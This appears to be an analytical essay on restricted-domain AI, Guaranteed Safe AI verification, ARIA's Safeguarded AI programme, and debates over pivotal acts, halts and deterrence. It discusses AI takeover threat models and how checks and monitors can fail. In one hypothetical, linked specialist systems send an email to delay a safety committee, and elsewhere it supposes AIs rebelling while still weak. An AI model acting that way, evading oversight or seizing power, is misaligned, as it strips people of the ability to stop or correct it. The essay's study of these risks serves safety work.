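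Leaving things out of a specification creates its own problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a perfect theory of physics isn't enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. Engineers who want a harmless dye must therefore give the AI some of those facts, test for toxicity themselves, or use a stand-in for toxicity, such as a list of known poisonous groups of atoms. But a strong search may well find a dye that avoids everything on the list and is still poisonous, which would be another proxy problem, like rewarding recorded success.

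### Checking the answer

Formal proofs are the easiest output to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can read even if they can't follow the proof. A checker is also hard to fool. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that a program with a proof has to be correct in all cases, not just the ones someone tested. An AI rewarded by a proof checker can't raise its score with a persuasive description, the way the scanner designer could with the technician.

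No small program can check all the effects of a physical design. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people don't know all the rules of a domain and so might not recognise an AI's solution even if they saw it in advance. Its example is someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. They could trace every pipe and still not expect cold air, because nobody at the time knew how compressing and expanding a gas moves heat. Tic-tac-toe doesn't have this problem because a person can work through every possible game.

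The 11th-century reader could build the air conditioner and see that it cools the room, but wouldn't learn what else it does. Engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as safe coolants around 1930, and the gases passed every test anyone had thought of until chemists worked out in 1974 that they could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

Suppose inspectors have a check that passes 95% of good designs and 10% of harmful ones. If h is the share of the AI's designs that are harmful, then among the designs that pass

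harmful share = 0.10h / [0.10h + 0.95(1 − h)]

If 1% of designs are harmful, the share of designs passing inspection that are harmful is 0.001 / 0.9415, or about 0.1%. If half are harmful, the share is 0.05 / 0.525, or about 9.5%. The second share is about ninety times larger, even though the inspectors were equally careful in both cases. Passing inspection divides the odds that a design is harmful by 9.5, so the result depends heavily on the odds before inspection.

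| Harmful designs before checking | After one check | After two independent checks | Chance that at least one of twenty parts is harmful, with one check each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 21% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 86% |
| 90% | 49% | 9% | Over 99.9% |

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. But two teams of inspectors who learned the same physics will probably miss the same things. If a harmful design passes the first check because of a gap in human knowledge, it will pass the second for the same reason, so in the worst case the second check adds nothing.

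A company that sells a thousand machines can withdraw them after the first one injures somebody. But an act such as releasing machines that copy themselves can happen only once, so 9.5% is the chance of disaster. That is well below the risk of almost 50% that Yudkowsky would accept, but a government would be very unlikely to agree to it.

The inspectors also couldn't be sure of either number. An AI that has never designed such a machine has no record from which to estimate h. They could estimate the pass rate by testing their check on known harmful designs, but they would have to catch about 300 in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of harmful designs pass. Even then, they would have learned only about the kinds of harm that people had thought of.

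This is a good argument for restricting the AI's knowledge as well as checking its work. An AI with no reason to harm anyone should produce fewer harmful designs, which lowers h. One that knows nothing about its inspectors can't tailor a design to get past them, which lowers the pass rate for harmful designs. Restriction doesn't reduce honest mistakes, though, and these could make h large in a field as new as nanotechnology.

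### Proving safety against a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring physical designs closer to the standard of proofs. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

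An output takes effect only after the verifier has approved it. The AI that produced it can be of any kind, and nobody has to understand how it works. If the three parts are good enough, even a hostile general-purpose model could safely be used to design a scanner, and there would be much less need to limit its knowledge.

Some tasks require far more knowledge in the world model than others. Developers who want an AI to translate a program from one programming language to another need only describe the program's inputs and what an attacker could do. Deciding which DNA sequences a laboratory may safely make requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

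The verifier doesn't always have to examine every possible future. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller steadies a mirror in the scanner by halving its error at every tick. The square of the error then falls by three quarters each time, so the mirror must settle, however far out of place it starts. Checking this takes one line of algebra. For complicated machines, an AI could search for a quantity that likewise always falls, and a small, trusted program could check that it does.

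But any such proof is about the model. If the world model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a policy is provably safe for n steps according to the model, then Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the policy will be safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, a machine that runs for 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of being safe. Over 10,000 steps, the chance falls to 37%.

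In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach has only moved the problem "around a bit". Developers must now convince people that the world model matches the world, he says, and he would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the approach to the modelling that structural engineers do for bridges, and doubts that the promised kind of real-world proof exists.

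Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The first reply is sound, but the second is a problem for restricted-domain AI, because an AI could use a model that accurate to plan a takeover.

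The world model may therefore have to contain the knowledge that the developers excluded from the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it will often have to cover human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both understandable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would amount to a general AI.

One suggestion is to list everything people might do, without predicting what they will do, and prove the system safe in every case. This works well for a lift, where engineers can prove that the doors never open between floors, whatever buttons passengers press and in whatever order. It works badly when the danger comes from how people respond. If an AI writes a message and its readers might do anything at all, they might start a war, so no message can be proven safe. To let harmless messages through, the developers would have to rule out some reactions,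 which requires psychology.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach, but one commenter asks how anyone would produce such a list for human psychology. Another calls the claim that useful approximations of this sort are feasible "risible", though a reply defends part of the plan and says it has real value for software security.

A brain scanner is more like the lift. Engineers could try to prove that it never heats tissue by more than one degree. They would need a model of light and tissue to do this, but not a model of what people want. But they couldn't use this kind of proof to show that the copied researchers will use their extra time well.

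When a proof does require a model of people, both the checker and whoever finds the proof must read that model. The checker is too simple to misuse it. But if finding the proof is hard enough to need an AI, that AI will have the excluded knowledge, even if the AI that drew up the design does not. Developers could limit what the proof-finding AI can output, as with the proof oracle, but they could no longer rely on its ignorance.

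Dalrymple and colleagues would train their theorem prover only on mathematics and computer science, and let it interact only with a formal proof system. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the world beyond those subjects, which would limit its potential to seek power. That seems right for politics and psychology, but the computer science literature describes processors, networks and security flaws, so the prover would learn much of what Yudkowsky counts as big-picture awareness. A prover for optics would not need most of that material.

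### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is backing tools of this kind with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was Dalrymple, who also devised the octopus test for training data. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Part of the money was for specialised AI systems that would use the tools.

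ARIA abandoned the specialised systems in November 2025. Dalrymple said in the interview that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought most of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed were likely to arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the general tools.

The programme also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its organisers had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but now consider that hope disproved. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It now has one branch for tools and another for applications,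 and is due to end in late 2027. The applications branch starts with eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to build a specialised system, since a programme that had money for such systems decided that general-purpose models would soon make them unnecessary. But ARIA didn't find that specialised systems were unsafe or incapable, and its reasons had little to do with limiting what an AI knows. A restricted project could use the same tools, because a proof checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof.

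A world model can require a lot of human knowledge. In one of ARIA's earlier projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than eighty people who work in the medicines industry to model its supply chain. Modelling a scanner's effect on the world would also take many interviews, although modelling its optics would take none.

### Building and deploying

A proof about a design doesn't guarantee that the finished machine matches it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The researchers propose extending the proofs to the chips and sensors, and using components that are certain to reveal tampering.

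In a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified software components have already withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Ammann notes that the work of verifying software has historically grown much too fast as systems get larger, and she hopes AI will change this.

The builders of a scanner would also have to measure every lens and test every batch of dye. This is slow, but it lets them make mistakes while the consequences are still small, which no one can do by looking at a blueprint. They can scan a mouse before a person, and start one copied researcher before the other forty-nine. If the first copy behaves strangely, they can stop. Self-copying machines spread across the world would not give them that chance. When several acts would be equally decisive, this is a strong reason to prefer the one that people can carry out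 in stages.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar precautions for systems in use. A system could have permission to run for a limited time, then shut down unless the verifier approves it again. Monitors would check whether events still match the world model, and a simpler backup would take over if they didn't. These precautions suit a scanner much better than an irreversible act.

They also want the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the safety specification. This is impossible for a pivotal act if the specification is about humanity's long-run prospects, because Yudkowsky defines the act by its consequences a billion years later. The engineers can hope to prove that the scanner is safe to switch on, but they still have to judge whether using it will turn out well.

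### Joining specialists together

Designing a scanner takes several specialties, and a single narrow system would cover only one of them. Drexler would therefore link specialized systems, much as an engineering firm combines specialists, with one system dividing the task and others handling optics, structures or electronics. He warns that safe components can make up a risky whole. He also says that finding means to an end is a matter of degree, and that the same range of methods covers both circuit design and strategic planning.

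A hypothetical project links four systems. One designs lenses, another predicts image quality, a third predicts delays from the project's records, and a fourth drafts emails. A search program tries combinations of their outputs and picks the one with the highest estimated chance of finishing on time. That estimate is 70% if the project sends its design to the safety committee this month, but 85% if it first sends an email that gets the committee's meeting postponed, so the program sends the email.

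None of the four systems has a concept of power, and the search program only compares numbers. But the combined system has acted on a fairly accurate prediction of what happens when people lose the chance to stop it, which is close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. His modular chief executive works the same way, except that its designers intend the result.

The dangerous knowledge entered through the delay predictor and the email writer, whose training data were about people. Auditors should therefore treat linked specialists as a single system trained on all of their data. If that training would give a single system too much knowledge about people, restricting each specialist separately isn't enough.

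One remedy is to have a person carry each result from one system to the next, so that the search program can't consult the delay predictor or send an email by itself. The project as a whole still has strategic awareness, but the staff supply it. Carlsmith agrees that human involvement could be a useful check on systems made of parts, but he expects pressure towards full automation because people will slow the systems down more and more as AI gets faster.

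How much people slow the process depends on which links they handle. Suppose a scanner design requires 10,000 exchanges between systems. At one second each, the exchanges take less than three hours. If a person spends half an hour on each, they take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, which is longer than the longest window Yudkowsky allows. Extra staff would help only with exchanges that don't have to wait for one another.

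But most of those exchanges would probably be between the lens designer and its simulator, and would contain no information about people. If the developers automate these and have people handle only the 200 that cross from one specialty to another, the human work takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. That is a modest delay even for a project with only three months to spare. The delay would be much longer for a task like running a company, where nearly every exchange involves people.

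Human steps can be ineffective as well as slow. Carlsmith adds that if a person's part in the process doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI performs it. Someone who approves 200 transfers without understanding them only delays them. Ammann wants AI tools to help a small team direct and audit a much larger number of AI agents, by drawing attention to hidden assumptions and to the decisions that people need to make. Such tools could help people do their part both faster and more carefully. But a tool that explains technical work to people needs a detailed model of how people think, and it would filter what they see. In a restricted project, it would need at least as much scrutiny as the system that designs the scanner.

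## Whether a single decisive act is a sound aim

Suppose a project has a narrow AI, a scanner design that has passed inspection and the staff to build it. The project would still be planning to change everyone's future without asking everyone. Some people who take the danger from AI very seriously think no project should have such a plan.

### The argument for the aim

The argument goes roughly like this:

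1. Several projects will learn to build AI that could kill everyone, probably within a few years of each other.
2. One project's caution doesn't make another project careful.
3. As methods spread and computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to build such AI, eventually perhaps on a home computer.
4. Sooner or later someone will launch an AI that nobody controls, unless something stops the careless projects or protects everyone else from them.
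5. People can't do either with present means, so the first careful project should use its AI to do it.

The least careful project can account for almost all of the risk. Suppose nine projects each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a tenth has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.7, or 30.6%. Making the nine careful projects perfectly safe would lower it only to 30%.

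In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, accepts most of this argument. He agrees that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction, but he rejects step 5.

One of his readers also questioned step 4, suggesting that a safe AI could protect people while other projects continued. It could help produce vaccines against new viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and arrange compromises between rivals. The same reader later conceded that precautions might slow the safe project so much that careless ones overtook it. Steven Byrnes, in a 2022 essay on defending the world against out-of-control AIs, was also pessimistic, because destroying things is generally easier than protecting them and careful people would forbid their AI to do many things that an uncontrolled AI could do freely.

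Defenders might at least get some practice against weaker AIs. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI whose makers will replace it within months may rebel while it is still weak, because a small chance of winning is better for it than none. An AI without full strategic awareness may also rebel early, because it misjudges its chances or has a goal much smaller than controlling the world. People could learn a lot from defeating such systems, though not necessarily enough to defeat a strong one.

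The people who control the first general AI may find the argument convincing whether or not it is sound. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that they will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if the attempt is risky.

### What the intention does to a project

Critch worries mainly about the years before the act. He criticizes the plan to shut down all other AI projects by force, even if nobody gets hurt. A project with this plan might hack into competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, run media campaigns against them or threaten them. It would have to hire people who could tolerate being everyone else's adversary, and other institutions wouldn't want to work with it. As it grew, its members would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before a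 competitor could stop them.

News of the plan would spread as people changed jobs. Competitors would then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The plan could therefore increase the danger even if nobody carried it out.

Critch also doubts that the project has to act alone. Before the project has general AI, it will probably develop other abilities that it can show to influential people who didn't believe they were possible. Those people can then help regulate AI. He does think humanity should have a way to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics, but he doesn't want AI developers to be in charge of planning it.

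In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one reader objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than those of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that a pivotal act requires preparation, so its supporters have to count the harm the preparation does. Another reader thought that supporters of pivotal acts were just much more pessimistic than he was about persuading global institutions, and wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

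Some defenders compare an AI project that performs a decisive act to a fire department, which puts out fires without first asking everyone's opinion. But residents have authorised the fire department in advance, and they can usually see the fire. The AI project would be acting on a prediction that many people don't accept, with powers that nobody gave it.

Critch's objection is weaker against a brain scanner, which doesn't damage anyone's property. The project could hire ordinary scientists and tell them what they were building. But outsiders would want to know what the fifty researchers intended to do with their advantage, and if they intended to stop every other project, all of Critch's concerns would apply again.

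### Pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argues that the world could change course without any one institution forcing it to. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that disables any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it. He thinks a process is safer because it changes the world a piece at a time, and easier because it alarms fewer people. He doesn't claim that humanity will manage the coordination.

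Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that vague proposals easily sound less frightening. Another commenter suspected that a non-nuclear pulse would need an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile, possibly into another country. If the system monitored ten million machines and wrongly flagged one in a million of them each year, it would fire at ten innocent owners per year.

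Yudkowsky is right that a measure doesn't become gentle just because many institutions carry it out, but it still matters who agrees to it. States that negotiate a monitoring system can set limits on it and demand a way to appeal. A process also suits restricted-domain AI quite well, because no single system has to be decisive. One system could find software flaws and another could design sensors, while governments made the decisions.

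### Many small contributions

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He expects many AI systems to reduce the danger gradually, and he objects to the power that a single act would require. He argues that a laboratory able to restrict computers everywhere could also dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly regard it as a threat to their existence. In his view, preferring this route to ordinary politics requires extreme confidence that ordinary politics will fail. He gives the necessary policy change, though historically unusual, a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

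Christiano isn't optimistic about politics either. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. His case for gradual progress therefore depends a good deal on AI helping with safety early enough.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* takes up this problem. He is most afraid that AI will greatly speed up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans. If AI made capabilities research ten times faster and didn't help with safety research, one calendar year would bring ten years of progress in capability and one year in safety. He wants developers to try very hard to automate safety research, even though that could fail in many ways. A restricted-domain AI could do little of this work, because most of it requires knowledge of AI systems.

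A critic on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, thinks the concept of a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one. The critic argues that people struggle to know where to begin with reducing the danger from AI, whereas anyone can brainstorm about nanobots that destroy GPUs. The critic compares AI to a nuclear power station, which gets most of its safety from layers of protection that keep small failures from spreading, even though heroic firefighters may save it once. The critic also challenges readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

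Defenders of the concept reply that AI is too new for the past to be much of a guide, and that a collection of vaguely helpful measures may never end the danger. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for fifty years is about 0.5%. Halving the annual risk once raises this to only about 8%. But if the annual risk halves every five years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 35%, although no single halving was decisive. The risk does have to keep falling towards zero, as the defenders argue, but many modest measures could achieve this, as the critic argues.

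### Time pressure after the act

Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes how an act could succeed completely and still leave people in a hurry. In the scenario, a group of people with enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that turns them into software, gives them unlimited time to think and removes the threat from all rival projects. They plan to keep enhancing themselves and to study carefully what goals a superintelligence should have before launching one. As a precaution, they try each new enhancement on only a quarter of the group.

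The most recently enhanced quarter then discovers that the enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude it, and it would then lose all influence over the superintelligence. Its members therefore have a strong reason to launch soon. They are also the most capable minds in the group, so they may well persuade the others.

The superintelligence they launch may have badly chosen goals, because people who can build one aren't necessarily good at finding flaws in their plans for it. Cederborg gives an example from a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligence would do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. For many years, no one noticed that one version of it gives a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

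Ordinary politics could create the same pressure. Suppose the launch of a superintelligence requires a two-thirds majority, and the largest faction has 70% support but is losing one percentage point a year. It has a little over three years to approve a launch before it loses the required majority.

In Arbital's brain-scanning example, the fifty researchers would run at 10,000 times normal speed. They would live through ten years in less than nine hours, so a faction could form and take control while everyone outside was asleep. The project could pause the copies regularly and require outside consent for any launch, but these safeguards would use up some of the extra time, and the outsiders might have factions of their own.

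Cederborg concludes that people should analyse possible goals now and not count on having time later. That seems right, but his scenario is a weak reason to avoid a decisive act, because a group that still had competitors could have the same internal quarrels and less time to settle them.

### How rivals would respond

Other states might not let a project get that far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States can already threaten one another's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, and a state that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance has much less reason to make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to nuclear deterrence and say they are analysing it, not advocating attacks. They contrast it with a pivotal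 act, in which one group, which might not be a state, would use AI to do something like melt all GPUs.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team doubt that this kind of deterrence would be stable. They point out that states would need to see a rival's progress and be able to sabotage it before the rival gained a decisive advantage. Projects would also need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing their AI, but not so much that other states couldn't watch and interfere.

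A brain scanner project would be easy for a rival to attack, because the human builders, repeated experiments and mouse trials that make it safer also make it slow. If the experiments alone took eighty weeks, and a rival needed ten weeks to notice the project and twenty to prepare an attack, the rival would have fifty weeks to spare. Machines that destroyed every GPU in an afternoon would be much harder to stop, but a restricted-domain AI couldn't carry out that act. Deterrence therefore works best against the acts that are safest in other respects.

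Good intentions might not prevent a hostile response. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that a state probably couldn't tell a rival's safe AI from an unsafe one, because it would have to trust that its enemy hadn't made a mistake. If states believed that the first powerful AI would decide everything, they might launch nuclear weapons at the first sign of unusual activity. Even a safe AI would greatly strengthen whatever values it had, and the same post predicts that many people and governments would resent that.

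### Whether a narrow project would be less provocative

Other states would have one less reason to fear a narrow project, because an AI that knew nothing about people or computers would be much less likely to escape and turn against them. But they would still have reason to fear the project's owners. Fifty foreign researchers thinking 10,000 times faster than everyone else would be an enormous threat, even if the AI that designed the scanner was as harmless as AlphaFold. The owners could reduce this fear by letting each major power choose some of the fifty researchers. That would probably reassure rivals more than any fact about the training data, but it would require an agreement.

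Rivals who did care about the training data would want to check it. Measuring how much computing power the project used wouldn't tell them enough. A common rule of thumb is that

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on about nine trillion letters of DNA took an estimated 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a language model of the same size on nine trillion tokens of web text would take just as many.

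Inspectors would therefore need access to the training run itself. The developers could save regular checkpoints and record a digital fingerprint of the data used between them. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen stretches of training to check whether the declared data produced the next checkpoint. If 5% of the stretches had used undeclared data, rerunning sixty would expose at least one of them about 95% of the time.

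This kind of check can't reveal training that happens later or on other computers, or what the AI inferred from the data it received. The inspectors would also learn much of what they needed to copy the project. Narrow projects may also be easier to hide. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see frontier projects at present, because training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but a narrow project may need far fewer. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a thousand chips could train a model like Evo 2 in about two months.

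A reader of Critch's first essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an obedient superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need political support, and someone who ruled the world wouldn't need AI, but everyone else needs some of both. The same reader recommended giving a dangerous AI as few abilities as the job allows, much as phone apps should have as few permissions as possible. Following this advice makes a project's AI safer, but the project then depends more on other people's cooperation.

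### From acts by AI to an international halt

MIRI has shifted towards politics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on giant AI experiments. Less than a week later, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that AI laboratories should "shut it all down". In the middle of that year, MIRI began to focus more on policy and communication.

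Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments would later use it to halt frontier AI, possibly for decades. In May 2025 they acknowledged that there wasn't enough political will for a halt, so they mainly asked governments to preserve the option. They compare this plan with three other possible futures and rate the risks of each.

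| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as at present | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

People who favour a halt made these judgments, and the low ratings in the first row presumably depend on states obeying the halt. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy, since people would still have to solve alignment.

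The US national project, in which the American government would build superintelligence first and use it to suppress competing projects, most resembles a pivotal act. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for this plan, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, controlling the AI and preventing abuse of power at home. If each challenge had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all seven would be about 21%.

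An international halt is closer to Critch's idea of a pivotal process, though it would probably involve much of the monitoring and force that Yudkowsky asked him about. Yudkowsky has since described his advice to humanity as "back off and augment", meaning people should become more intelligent before they try again to build superintelligence. Ammann's doubts about gatekeepers suggest that agreement may be a long way off.

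A halt wouldn't have to include all narrow AI. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt targets frontier AI and other dangerous activities, and they leave open how much computing power governments would have to monitor. Small protein models would probably remain legal. Whether larger narrow models did would depend on where governments drew the line. For example, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would rule out Evo 2 but allow a small chatbot trained on a lot of data about people. To permit Evo 2 and forbid the chatbot, governments would have to regulate training data and find a way to check compliance.

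Keeping an AI ignorant of people might not be enough to make it legal, either. Barnett and Scher count new technologies that the world isn't ready for, such as nanotechnology, among the factors that increase the danger. A government that agreed with them might forbid an AI from designing nanomachines even if the AI had no strategic awareness.

The systems that remained legal would have much more time to be useful. A brain scanner that took eighty weeks to develop would no longer arrive too late, and states could build it together. Doctors could spend years testing a drug that enhanced intelligence. If the halt lasted for decades, even genetically enhanced children could grow up and work on alignment.
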